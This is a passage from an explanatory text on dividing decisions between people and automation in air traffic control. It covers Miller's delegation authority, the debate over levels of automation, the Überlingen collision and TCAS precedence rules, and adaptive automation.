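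Parasuraman and colleagues treated risk as the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause. This works well for common, minor errors. If software sends one flight in 100 on a detour that wastes ten minutes, the expected delay is six seconds per flight. It works badly for a collision, because nobody has seen enough failures of a new system to estimate the probability. The human criteria can also conflict, since the same level of automation may relieve a heavy workload and erode a skill. The model has no formula for weighing these effects. It gives designers a sensible order for asking questions, but two designers could reach different answers.

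Wickens and Parasuraman had already helped edit the National Research Council's 1998 report on air traffic control, which used an earlier version of the scheme. The panel combined gathering and analysing information into one dimension, and graded automation on it by features such as whether the software filters information, gives a confidence level and checks that its sources agree. The panel recommended a high level of automation for these tasks, as long as it was reliable.

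The panel recommended a high level of automation for choosing an action only when there was little uncertainty or risk. Otherwise, the computer should go no further than suggesting one option, just short of level 5. Any system that went further would need safeguards against the loss of vigilance, situation awareness, skill and teamwork.

The panel wanted controllers to carry out actions by hand or voice when the computer had done most of the choosing, because this would encourage them to review what they were about to do. Similarly, it said that when an instruction is sent to an aircraft as text, the pilot should have to load it into the flight management system, rather than having it load automatically.

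This extra step gives people a chance to catch an error, but they can also complete the step without thinking. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' experiment made every diagnosis themselves and still did worse when the chatbot's advice was wrong.

### What a supervisor delegates

Miller thought the four stages were still too coarse. A designer could specify that the automation decides where to point the sensors and reports those decisions to the operator, instead of describing the system's automation of information gathering as "high".

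His 2005 scheme has three dimensions. *Abstraction* is how broad the delegated task is. *Aggregation* is how many resources go with it, such as aircraft, sensors or money. *Authority* is how freely the subordinate can decide. An assistant who can spend $5,000 of the company's money without asking has more autonomy than one who needs approval for anything over $100. Because the supervisor grants authority over the task and over the resources separately, a full description names the task, the resources and the authority over each.

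In Miller's scheme, a system's level of automation rises if any of these increases. Unlike Sheridan and Verplank's levels, however, Miller's can't always be ranked. If one system is higher in one respect and lower in another, there may be no way to say which is more automated. For example, one program may fly a single aircraft without asking, while another controls ten aircraft but must ask before moving any of them.

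Miller distinguishes seven degrees of authority. For each degree, the last column of the table gives the nearest of the ten levels, though the match is approximate.

| Authority | What the subordinate may do | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Plan and act without telling the supervisor | 8–10 |
| Inform | Plan and act, but must report it; the supervisor can't override | 7 |
| Override | Plan and act unless the supervisor steps in | 6 |
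| Approval | Plan, but act only once the supervisor approves | 5 |
| Recommend | Suggest a plan; the supervisor decides what to do and who does it | 2–4 |
| Monitor | Watch the supervisor's work and criticize it | None |
| None | Nothing, because the supervisor hasn't delegated the task | 1 |

Under monitor authority, the person plans first and the computer responds, so it has no counterpart among the ten levels. It suits the complementary rule, under which the traffic manager plans some routes by hand and the software checks them for crowding.

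Miller points out that a supervisor with override authority may not be able to step in quickly enough, and that stepping in could make the system unstable. A pilot who cancels an automatic turn halfway through is left with a banked aircraft and has to decide at once where to point it.

Miller shows how authority can vary within a task using the example of "overfly target", in which an unmanned aircraft flies close enough to a target to photograph it. The operator can delegate the whole task with one command, order its subtasks one at a time, or specify each waypoint along the route. The operator can also give the software different authority over each subtask.

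| Subtask | Authority | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Get airborne | Approval | The software proposes how to get an aircraft into the air and waits for consent |
| Fly to the target | Full | The software chooses a route and flies it without reporting |
| Photograph the target | Recommend | The software suggests how to take the picture; the operator decides |
| Destage (Miller's name for the final subtask) | Inform | The software finishes the job and reports what it did |

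Software may also need authority over the resources it uses. In Miller's scheme, it might be free to use an army company's own aircraft but need permission to use one that belongs to the battalion. If the company's aircraft is being repaired, the software needs permission to borrow the battalion's, even if it already has full authority over the flight.

Labelling these subtasks separately can obscure how they affect one another. The operator decides how to photograph the target, but the software has already chosen the route, which determines the direction from which the aircraft arrives. If the sun is in the wrong place, the operator's authority over the photograph may be of little use. The operator could solve this by requiring an approach from the south, without having to approve the whole route.

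Miller also notes that designers can't always choose how much authority to give the automation. If a person can't inspect individual movements of the flight controls, the automation must have full or inform authority over them. Military rules may require a person to approve every weapons release, in which case the automation can never have more than approval authority for that subtask.

### Five ways to delegate

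A supervisor also has to tell the subordinate what to do. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* lists five ways to do this, each giving the subordinate a different duty. The storm examples are invented.

| What the supervisor gives | Example | The software's duty |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Get every flight past the storm with less than 20 minutes' delay | Achieve it by any available means |
| A plan | Send every flight around the north side | Follow it, whatever the result |
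| A prohibition | Stay out of the neighbouring sector | Avoid it |
| A requirement | Bring every flight back to its planned route before Chicago | Include it |
| Priorities | Avoiding crowded sectors matters more than saving time | Get the best overall result |

For all of these except priorities, the software must report if it can't do what the supervisor asked.

Software given a goal and software given a plan may choose the same routes until conditions change. If the storm spreads north, software with the goal can switch to the south side without the manager's approval. Software with the plan must keep using the north side as long as that is possible, even if the flights arrive an hour late. The plan makes the software easier to predict, but the manager has to notice when the plan is no longer a good one.

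Miller calls a set of priorities a *policy*. Each rule in a policy adds or subtracts points if it is true of a possible outcome, and the software picks the outcome with the highest total. Suppose the manager subtracts one point for each minute of delay and 15 points for entering a crowded sector. A 12-minute detour scores −12 and a direct route through the crowded sector scores −15, so the software picks the detour. If the storm grows and the detour takes 18 minutes, the software switches to the direct route. The manager wrote both rules but may still not expect the switch, because it depends on a delay that keeps changing.

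Miller suggests using a policy when a supervisor must give instructions long in advance and can't foresee the circumstances. He and his colleagues developed one to allocate battlefield communications capacity according to a commander's priorities.

Miller's prototype for planning unmanned combat aircraft missions was an early version of Playbook, an interface named after a sports team's book of plays. It accepted plans and requirements. To plan an attack on an airfield, the operator chose that type of mission and had to specify a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. If the target was too far for the aircraft's fuel, the software reported that it couldn't make a plan.

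The supervisor must know the subordinate's limits, and both must understand the instructions the same way. If a traffic manager says "the north side" and means north of the whole line of storms, software that routes traffic around the north side of each storm cell will follow the instruction but still surprise the manager.

### Three designs for the same storm

Suppose 30 flights an hour need new routes, each flight has eight equally likely options, and the manager needs a minute to judge each option.

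A designer using the ten levels might choose level 6 for the whole job. The software picks each route, announces it, and gives the manager a short time to veto it. Until the announcement, the manager has 3 bits of uncertainty about each flight. Judging every route would take the manager 30 minutes of every hour, but the software proceeds even if the manager judges none.

A designer who uses the four-stage model and follows the National Research Council panel would have the software gather and analyse the information and suggest one route, which the manager sends. The manager also spends 30 minutes an hour on this, but knows every route because the manager sends each one. Uncertainty remains about the earlier stages. If the software leaves a flight off the list because its position data arrived late, the manager has no suggestion to judge and may not notice the omission.

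With Miller's scheme, the manager can delegate the job within limits. The software has full authority to use two sectors, which leaves two possible routes, and needs approval to use a third. If 24 of the flights fit within the first two sectors and six need the third, the software can route the 24 itself and needs approval for the six.

| Design | Manager's time per hour | What the manager can't foresee |
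|---|---|---|
| Level 6 for every route | Up to 30 minutes | Each route, until the software announces it |
| Software suggests, manager sends | 30 minutes | Which flights the software will miss |
| Delegation within limits | About 8 minutes, including 2 to set the limits | Which of two routes each of 24 flights will take |

Delegation looks best here partly because most of the flights fit within the limits. If the storm moves into the first two sectors, all 30 flights may need approval at once, just when the manager is busiest. Waymo's cars overwhelmed its remote staff in much the same way during the power cut in San Francisco. A designer therefore has to test the limits under bad conditions as well as average ones.

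### Do levels help designers?

In 2018 a journal on cognitive engineering published a debate about whether levels of automation are useful in design. David Kaber, who had run some of the main experiments on them with Endsley, wrote the lead paper. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he acknowledged several criticisms, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome and that they don't address the right design question.

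Kaber nevertheless wanted to keep the levels and make them more detailed. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he admitted that experiments had given inconsistent results but thought the levels were handy and the best thing researchers could offer designers. He also pointed out that SAE, an engineering society, had adopted levels to describe automated driving.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a convenient model isn't much use if it predicts badly. They re-examined the four experiments in Onnasch and colleagues' meta-analysis whose participants were not students. Routine performance got worse with more automation in one experiment, didn't change significantly in two, and improved in the one with airline pilots. The experiments used very different tasks and found few significant differences of any kind, so they are better evidence that the question is open than that levels of automation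 have no effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning also cited practitioners who had tried levels and given them up. A working group reported to the FAA in 2013 that several airlines had first given their pilots rigid definitions of levels. The airlines learned from experience that the features of an autoflight system don't form a simple hierarchy, because pilots can select them independently. Three such features, each on or off, give eight combinations, and nobody can say whether using only the autopilot is a higher level than using only the automatic thrust control. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

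In 2014 a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked a workshop on automated drilling whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. Their silence is weak evidence, but he added that his technical group had considered the idea over five or six meetings and found it unfit for designing drilling automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning observe that SAE's levels exclude automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although these systems control a car's speed and direction. While working on highly automated nuclear plants, the two researchers had to decide whether a crew should deal with many separate automated systems or with one that coordinated them all, and whether one operator should communicate with the automation privately or with the whole crew listening. They found no useful guidance on these important design questions in research on levels.

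Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the approach. He argued that researchers could meet some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying his trade-off model of automation in some ways and elaborating it in others.

The two sides were partly arguing about different uses of levels. A scale that predicts performance poorly can still help a design team notice that it hasn't decided what happens when the operator doesn't answer. But even for that purpose, a level doesn't fully describe a system. One level 6 system might give the operator ten seconds to object and another ten minutes, which would make the operator's job very different. Ben Shneiderman's two-dimensional framework goes further by dropping the assumption that more automation means less human control.

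Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that they had no replacement, and argued that critics shouldn't need one to reject a theory that doesn't work. That is a fair point about science, but engineers still have to decide how much to automate.

### Analysing how people and machines depend on each other

In the same debate, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich argued in *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools* (2018) that designers should ask how people and machines will depend on each other instead of how much to automate. Johnson and colleagues had described a method for doing this in *Coactive Design* (2014).

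The designer first breaks the job into tasks and lists the abilities that each task requires. For each ability, the designer rates whether each candidate for the main work could do it all reliably, do it all but not reliably, contribute but need help, or not do it at all. The designer then rates whether each of the others could help, and whether their help would be essential, make the work more reliable or only make it more efficient.

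Each useful form of help leads to requirements for the interface. Johnson and colleagues group these requirements under *observability*, *predictability* and *directability*, meaning that each party must be able to see what the other is doing, anticipate what it will do next and influence it.

Software alone can detect that a storm cell has grown, but not reliably, because its radar picture may be several minutes old. A pilot near the cell can't follow the whole storm but could make the software more reliable by reporting what is ahead. The manager therefore needs to see how old the software's data are and know when it will next revise its routes. The software must also be able to accept the pilot's report. A designer who only chose between level 4 and level 6 could easily leave out all three features.

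Johnson and colleagues used the method in a virtual robotics contest that DARPA, the US military research agency, held in 2013, and their team came first out of 26. But one win isn't enough to tell how much the method helped and how much was due to the team's skill at programming robots. The ratings also depend on the designer's judgement of how reliable each party is, so designers face the same shortage of performance data that Price complained about. And while a designer can remember a scale of ten levels, a large system may have hundreds of abilities to rate.

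### Mixed levels for uncrewed boats

Some designers still use levels but assign different ones to different parts of a decision. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, did this for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats on surveillance missions. They adapted an eight-level NASA scale that divides a decision into observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. They named each level because the meaning of a level can be unclear from its number alone.

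They first built interfaces for two of the levels. At level 4, "task delegation", the software proposes tasks for the boats and the operator selects one. At level 6, "goal delegation", the operator sets goals, and the software creates tasks and starts the best one. The operator can intervene only after that task has begun. Two experts in naval operations tried both interfaces in a scenario that progressed from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither level was clearly better throughout.

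The researchers then combined them in a mixed design. The software gathers and interprets information at level 6, though the operator can still look at the unfiltered data. It suggests ranked actions at level 4, and the operator can add others. It carries out routine manoeuvres by itself, such as keeping the boats out of each other's way, but needs approval for actions that are dangerous or might escalate a conflict. Two more experts evaluated this version, and the researchers concluded that people preferred different levels at different steps.

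This closely resembles the National Research Council panel's 1998 recommendation for air traffic control, which favored plenty of automation for information and more caution about risky choices. But four experts are too few to establish a general preference, and van Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully evaluated the claimed benefits. They also warn that operators could become confused about who is in control, since the design lets people choose which actions need approval.

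The design's "human-approved" mode is confusing because the software acts either when the operator approves or when a visible countdown ends. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, acting at the end of a countdown is level 6, where the operator can veto an action, rather than level 5, where the operator must approve it. An operator who is busy with another boat would therefore "approve" a dangerous action by doing nothing. The designers could make the name accurate by having the software cancel the action when time runs out, but then a boat facing an acute threat might fail to respond because its operator was looking elsewhere.

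## Air traffic control: when, where and by whom a decision is taken

Levels of automation and delegation describe how much a computer may decide. In air traffic control, a designer also has to choose when and where the decision happens. A dispatcher can route a flight around a storm before it takes off, a traffic manager can divert a whole stream of flights an hour ahead, and a crew can turn when it sees the cloud. Each knows different things and has different options left.

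### Time, place and player

Arnaldo, Sáez and García (2012) set out a scheme for making these choices together in *HALA!*, a paper about the European research network of that name. The network began in 2010 and had more than 60 members, about half of them universities. It was part of SESAR, the programme to modernize Europe's air traffic management. Europe then had up to 600 sectors and more than 33,000 flights on a busy day, and planners expected traffic to double by 2030. The network thought air traffic automation relied on ideas that had not fundamentally changed for decades.

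One proposal was that the person or machine "ideally placed at each moment" should take each decision about an aircraft's path. The designer identifies that person or machine by making three choices.

| Choice | Options | Example for a storm |
|---|---|---|
| Best time | Strategic (well ahead) to tactical (just before) | Reroute before take-off, or turn at the cloud |
| Best place | Central, or local and autonomous | A control centre decides for all flights, or each aircraft for itself |
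| Best player | A person, automation or a mixture | The traffic manager chooses a route, or software does |

SESAR's research programme had used the four-stage model of automation, which doesn't cover when or where anyone makes the decision. The new scheme adds both. Arnaldo and colleagues assume that the best time hardly depends on the best place or player, and leave later research to confirm this. That seems unlikely, because a decision needed within ten seconds leaves no time to telephone a control centre, and their own rule for unexpected events uses the time available to choose both the place and the player. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments, so it is useful mainly for the questions it raises.

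### How far ahead to decide

Planning earlier makes better use of resources. A traffic manager who expects a sector to close in two hours can keep aircraft at the gate, spread the detours over several sectors and find extra controllers. With ten minutes' notice, the manager can do little except turn aircraft or have them circle. But forecasts, especially of the weather, become less accurate the further ahead they look. Arnaldo and colleagues would move decisions earlier until the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain from planning earlier.

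An invented example shows how to find that point. Suppose a storm is as likely to close a sector as to miss it. If the forecast predicts a closure, the manager sends every flight around the sector. If the forecast fails to predict a closure, each flight loses 15 minutes to a late diversion.

| When the manager decides | How often the forecast is right | Delay from a detour | Average delay per flight |
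|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours ahead | 60 per cent | 4 minutes | 5.0 minutes |
| 1 hour ahead | 80 per cent | 5 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| 20 minutes ahead | 95 per cent | 10 minutes | 5.4 minutes |

An hour ahead, for example, the average delay when the storm closes the sector is 7 minutes, because 80 per cent of flights lose 5 minutes and 20 per cent lose 15. When the storm misses, false alarms cause an average delay of 1 minute. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall average is 4 minutes.

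In this example, the best time to decide is an hour ahead. Deciding two hours ahead keeps the detours short, but the forecast is wrong too often. At 20 minutes the forecast is nearly always right, but the detours are long. If the two-hour forecast were right 80 per cent of the time, two hours ahead would become the best time, and the average delay would fall to 3.5 minutes.

The manager can decide about some flights later than others. An aircraft at the gate can often wait for a better forecast, but one about to pass its last convenient turning point can't. Arnaldo and colleagues ask how to design a system that plans further ahead when conditions are certain and less far ahead when they aren't. They also ask what happens to a late passenger when most decisions are made long in advance, and whether every airline would have to leave without them. With early planning, everyone knows where the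 aircraft should be, but a small delay at one gate can upset more of the plan.

### A storm and a near collision

Arnaldo and colleagues say that local automation should handle an unexpected event when there is little time to react and the event affects few aircraft or a small area. Local automation reacts quickly, uses only the resources of the aircraft involved and is unlikely to cause trouble elsewhere. When an event affects many aircraft over a large area and there is time, a central system should decide, with people playing an important part, supported by software.

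Suppose a storm will close a sector in an hour, and 40 flights plan to cross it. If a computer on each aircraft chose its own best detour, the flights might crowd into the same gap, as they might if each airline's program rerouted its own flights. The computers would then have to reroute them again, which is the kind of instability Arnaldo and colleagues fear. A central traffic manager can see all 40 flights and divide the gaps among them. People should lead this decision because it also involves matters that are hard to program, such as which airline has to accept the longest delay.

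Suppose two aircraft at 36,000 feet are a minute from colliding. Airliners carry a computer for this emergency, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will be at its closest. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, above 20,000 feet TCAS warns the crew about 48 seconds before that moment. At about 35 seconds it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. The two computers coordinate their advisories so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

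In this case the controller has at most 25 seconds before the advisory to notice the problem, choose a solution and explain it by radio. The TCAS computers have already measured the distance and can issue the advisory without a conversation. If each pilot then changes height at the standard 1,500 feet a minute for 30 seconds, the aircraft will be about 1,500 feet apart vertically. The decision affects two aircraft for about a minute, so it fits the rule for local automation well, although the pilots must still carry it out by hand.

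The rule is easy to apply in these two cases because the time available and the number of aircraft both lead to the same answer. It doesn't cover a sudden failure that affects hundreds of aircraft, such as the loss of communications in Philadelphia. Local automation might cause knock-on effects, while a central decision might come too late. Designers can prepare for some of these cases by agreeing on a fallback, such as wider spacing between aircraft whenever the radar system is partly out of service.

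*Automation in Human-Machine Networks* (Følstad, Engen et al., 2017) describes a similar division, based on interviews with four members of a project developing decision support for airports. One explained that controllers work in sequence, so a choice that seems good early on may force worse choices later. The project members wanted machines to take over the smaller decisions and negotiate detailed schedules between locations, so that people could think further ahead and across several locations. These were the developers' plans and don't show how controllers worked with the tool.

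### Should overall performance limit automation?

SESAR intended people to remain at the core of air traffic management. Arnaldo and colleagues object that this limits automation according to its effects on human performance, when it should be limited according to its effects on the whole system's performance. On their view, if software could run a sector with less delay and fewer dangerous errors, leaving controllers with less to do wouldn't be enough reason to reject it. They still expect people to be managers and decision-makers, but want each role to be justified by its results.

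Passengers would gain nothing from a controller who keeps a task out of habit and does it worse than a machine. But deciding what to count as performance, and over what period, is difficult. Suppose new software halves the average delay from two minutes to one, but fails on one day in 200. On those days, controllers who are out of practice have to take over, and the average delay is five hours. The long-run average is then about 2.5 minutes, longer than before the software was introduced. Yet there is an 86 per cent chance that a 30-day trial would include no failures, in which case the software would look excellent. This example also counts only delay, which is much easier to measure than the risk of a rare collision.

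Arnaldo and colleagues also give a warning that makes their own proposal harder to carry out. As systems become larger, more automated and more closely connected, it becomes harder to understand and predict their state. More of the important human decisions then happen during design, so safety depends less on preventing operators' mistakes and more on finding *latent conditions*, faults that sit unnoticed in a system until circumstances expose them. But if nobody can predict the state of a system, nobody can be confident about its overall performance before putting it into service. The network listed as open questions whether automation could make air traffic management simpler and whether uncertainty calls for human-centred decisions. (Cummings, who thinks uncertainty favours people, would say yes to the second.)

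Drogoul and Palanque reply from a human-centred position, though they too want better overall performance. They count people as part of the system whose performance matters, so a controller's inability to follow the automation is a defect in that system. They would allocate functions, responsibility and authority together, and work out in advance how people take over from automation and hand control back. The allocation also has to change when a person or a machine fails.

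Drogoul and Palanque doubt that training can make up for a bad design. The AUTOPACE research project suggested that training could prepare controllers for the automation that SESAR envisaged for 2050. Drogoul and Palanque raise Bainbridge's problem that skills deteriorate without practice, and add that these controllers would also have to learn new skills.

The reply identifies a gap in the scheme of time, place and player. If the best player can change from one moment to the next, everyone involved has to know when it has changed, and the network's paper doesn't explain how they would find out.

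### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 taking passengers from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 carrying cargo to Brussels were both flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Their paths crossed at right angles near Überlingen. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the events in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

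The controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. He was covering two workstations and trying to arrange the late arrival of a third aircraft at another airport. Technicians were working on the radar system, so his screen wasn't showing visual warnings of conflicts, and he didn't know this. The main telephone system was off and the backup had a fault. A German controller in Karlsruhe saw a warning of the conflict about two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach Zurich by telephone.

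| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 103 | Last moment for a normal descent that would keep the aircraft the required distance apart |
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS told the Boeing to descend faster |
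| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported its TCAS descent, but the controller didn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had started to descend on the controller's instruction before they received a TCAS instruction to climb. A copilot without assigned duties on the flight twice pointed out the TCAS instruction, but the crew kept following the controller. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended at the same time and the vertical distance between them stayed small.

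The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. If the Tupolev's crew had obeyed TCAS, the two aircraft would have moved apart vertically. The danger came from one crew following the controller while the other followed TCAS. The controller didn't know that TCAS had issued any instructions. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem and returned to the other workstation.

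The rules did not make clear who had authority. The Tupolev's manual treated air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions, but elsewhere prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller came first. The Boeing's operator had trained its crews to follow TCAS. Under international procedures, pilots were to use their own judgement. In the FAA's account, investigators concluded that both crews were following the procedures they had learned, although the BFU also listed the Tupolev's descent against the advisory as an immediate cause.

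TCAS did not solve the problem either. It could reverse its instructions if a crew did the opposite of what it had advised, but only under certain conditions. For example, one aircraft had to be more than 100 feet above or below the other in the new direction. Both aircraft were descending and stayed too close in height to meet the conditions, so TCAS kept telling the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Reversals were limited because a crew would soon stop trusting a system that kept changing its instructions.

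Arnaldo and colleagues' rule gives a clear answer for a case like this, with two aircraft, very little time and a local computer that has the geometry of the encounter. But over Überlingen it would have helped only if both crews had known that the controller no longer had authority over their altitude.

### Who has authority in a near collision

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, changed its procedures in November 2003. The change required pilots to follow a resolution advisory at once, even if a controller gave the opposite instruction, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004). ICAO allows an exception if obeying would endanger the aircraft. Stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings also take precedence over an advisory.

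An earlier near collision had prompted the review. On 31 January 2001, a controller in Japan confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend towards a DC-10. TCAS told the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend, but the 747's captain kept descending, partly because he feared that his aircraft would stall if he pulled up with the engines at idle. Investigators estimated that the 747 had enough speed to gain some height. The aircraft narrowly missed each other, and the 747's sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people on board.

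ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) gives two reasons for putting the computer's advisory ahead of the controller's instruction. A controller may not know that TCAS has issued an advisory, and may contradict it by accident. When both aircraft have TCAS, their advisories complement each other, so a pilot who does the opposite may fly into the path of the other aircraft. FlightGlobal adds that a controller's radar updates more slowly than TCAS and is less accurate, which matters most when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

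A rule that put controllers before TCAS would not have prevented the collision at Überlingen. The controller had not told the Boeing's crew to climb or stay level, so they could have followed that rule and still descended as TCAS instructed. Putting TCAS first works better because the computers give each aircraft a different instruction and the controller doesn't have to know about either one.

In a letter to governments in August 2002, ICAO pointed out that it had already told pilots, in its 1997 training guidance, to follow TCAS over a conflicting instruction, but other documents were less clear. ICAO's procedures also bar controllers from changing an aircraft's path after a pilot reports an advisory, until the pilot reports returning to the previous clearance, though controllers can still tell the crew about other traffic. This works only if the controller hears the pilot's report, which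 did not happen over Überlingen. The BFU therefore recommended developing a way to send advisories automatically to controllers.

An undated example from DHMI, Turkey's airports authority, shows the rule working. A controller told a Boeing 737 to climb, but TCAS told it to descend and told an Airbus A320 to climb. Both crews followed TCAS and reported it, and the controller acknowledged their reports without giving further instructions. The aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically and 1.6 nautical miles horizontally.

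Engineers also changed the software. According to *Follow the TCAS RA*, a bulletin from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, a later version addressed problems with reversals, though earlier versions are still allowed in some airspace. Pilots need both remedies, because better software can't separate two aircraft if one of the crews ignores it.

The rule limits the pilot's discretion, which may seem to go against human-centred design. The BFU accepted that a pilot should have the final say in principle, but argued that in this emergency the pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS. Arnaldo and colleagues take a similar position. The rule is also what Drogoul and Palanque ask for, since everyone can know beforehand who has authority and when it changes.

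### Automating functions or flights

TCAS takes authority for less than a minute. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, compares two ways to add automation during the rest of the flight. In the *function-based* approach, software takes over more of the work on every flight, perhaps detecting conflicts at first and later also resolving them. In the *constraint-based* approach, software handles some flights completely and the controller handles the others.

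The two approaches give the controller different jobs. Suppose a sector has 20 flights. Under the function-based approach, the controller shares all 20 with the software and may spend much of the time checking its proposals. Under the constraint-based approach, the software might take 12 routine flights and leave the eight difficult ones to the controller. De Rooij argues that the second approach avoids mixed authority over any one flight and some familiar problems of automation, including skill loss and boredom.

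The designer has to decide which flights the software will control. De Rooij studied this with professional controllers from the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. In a first simulation, controllers could choose which flights to delegate and mostly ignored the computer's suggestions. Most rejected a division by area, in which software would control one sector and a person the next. They preferred to divide flights by how much each would interact with others.

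In another experiment, controllers looked at snapshots of real traffic and rated the complexity of one added flight. Their ratings differed, but they reliably picked out the simplest and most complex flights. Complexity depended mostly on whether the flight might come close to others. A designer may therefore not need to divide decisions between controller and computer differently for each controller, at least in the clearest cases.

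In a more realistic simulation, controllers preferred dividing flights by their interactions to a simpler division by traffic flow, and the interaction-based division was slightly more efficient. The experiment also exposed a new problem, the *mixed conflict*, in which a flight under the controller's authority is heading towards one that the software controls. Although each flight is clearly assigned, the controller and the software still have to coordinate which one gives way. De Rooij concludes that the software should be able to give the same instructions as a controller and should follow the same agreements with neighbouring centres.

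These results suggest that experienced controllers can work with such a system, but a simulation can't show whether they would keep their skills over several years. If the software failed, the controller in the example would suddenly have to manage 12 more flights, without having made any of the decisions that put them where they are. Under the function-based approach, the controller might know all 20 flights, but only slightly. A fair comparison of the two approaches would have to include such a failure, with enough flights to make it difficult to handle.

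A routine flight can become complex when a storm forces another aircraft towards it. If the software keeps control of the flight, it may have to handle a case it wasn't designed for. If it hands the flight to the controller, the controller gets extra work just as the traffic becomes more difficult. Dividing traffic by flight therefore works best when the software can recognize early that a flight is about to become complex.

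European planners want more automation partly because of a shortage of controllers, growing traffic and concern for the environment. SESAR's plans would give people a more supervisory and strategic role over the coming decades. In May 2025, when de Rooij published the thesis, Maastricht was developing a shared airspace in which software would fully control simple, routine flights and controllers would handle the complex ones. De Rooij didn't expect fully autonomous air traffic control in the near future, and recommended combining the two approaches. Other European researchers have worked on CODA, a digital assistant meant to change the division of tasks as a controller's workload changes.

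## Changing the division of decisions during operation

A fixed division of decisions between a person and software may not suit both quiet and busy periods. Suppose a traffic manager has five flights to reroute in a quiet hour and 40 in the next, when a storm arrives, and each route takes two minutes to work out by hand. Doing them all by hand would take 10 minutes in the quiet hour but 80 minutes in the storm. If software does them all, the manager gets through the storm but gradually loses practice, because the software also works out the routes in the quiet hour.

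Engineers at EdF, the French electricity company, designed a prototype control system for their next nuclear plant to address this problem. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that the system let operators choose, as they worked, how much of a procedure the computer would carry out. Operators may want more automation when events move too fast for them to go step by step. They may want less when they have information the computer lacks, for example that a pump is about to come back from maintenance, or when they need the practice. EdF ran the prototype on a plant simulator, but nobody published an evaluation of it.

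EdF's prototype is an example of *adaptable automation*, in which the operator changes the division of tasks during operation. In *adaptive automation*, the machine changes it. Some systems allow both. (Researchers don't use the words consistently. O'Hara and Higgins call all of these systems adaptive and treat the operator's command as one more thing that can set off a change.)

### Who should make the change

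If the machine changes the division of decisions, the operator doesn't have to notice that a change is needed, choose one and make it, but becomes less certain about who is doing what. An operator who makes the changes knows the current division but has to do that extra work. Automating the management of the division therefore involves the same trade-off between workload and unpredictability as automating the tasks themselves.

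Adaptive automation adds uncertainty about which flights will pass between the manager and the software, and when. It does not add uncertainty about routes, because once software has a flight, the manager is equally unsure which route it will choose, whoever handed the flight over. The manager can learn from a notice that a change has just happened, but not when the next one will come.

Suppose the division changes 12 times an hour. If the manager needs ten seconds to recognize, choose and make each change, managing the division takes two minutes an hour. If the software makes the changes and the manager only spends three seconds reading a notice of each, it takes 36 seconds. This saves only 84 seconds an hour, but mostly in the busiest minutes. But a manager who misses a notice may send a flight a second, conflicting route, or may leave it heading for the storm because the manager and the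 software have each left the rerouting to the other.

O'Hara and Higgins point out that operators who are already busy sometimes decide not to ask for help, because asking is itself a task. They also note that a change the operator didn't request can disorient or distract, and may briefly worsen performance. A designer can compromise by having the software suggest a change and wait for consent. The operator then doesn't have to notice that a change is needed, but still has to answer, so the software can't help an operator who is too busy to reply.

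The engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki concluded that in some emergencies, such as certain engine failures during take-off, there is no time to wait for an answer. Even so, Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan suggested that operators may resist a machine that stops them from doing what they want, though they can accept one that does what they have failed to do.

### How an adaptive system decides

An adaptive system detects a trigger, infers from it that the operator needs more or less help, changes the division of decisions and notifies the operator. Suppose software monitors how quickly a controller answers radio calls. When the answers slow down, which is the trigger, the software infers that the controller is overloaded, takes over the routine messages and lights up a label to show this. When the answers speed up again, it hands the routine messages back to the controller.

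Inferring the need for help is the weakest step, because the software can't observe that need directly. Engineers have tried several kinds of trigger, each with its own weakness.

| Trigger | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An event | A reactor shuts down, so software silences that reactor's alarms | The event may not make the job harder for this operator |
| The operator's performance | The operator misses changes on a display, so software takes over another task | Results may get worse only after the operator is in trouble |
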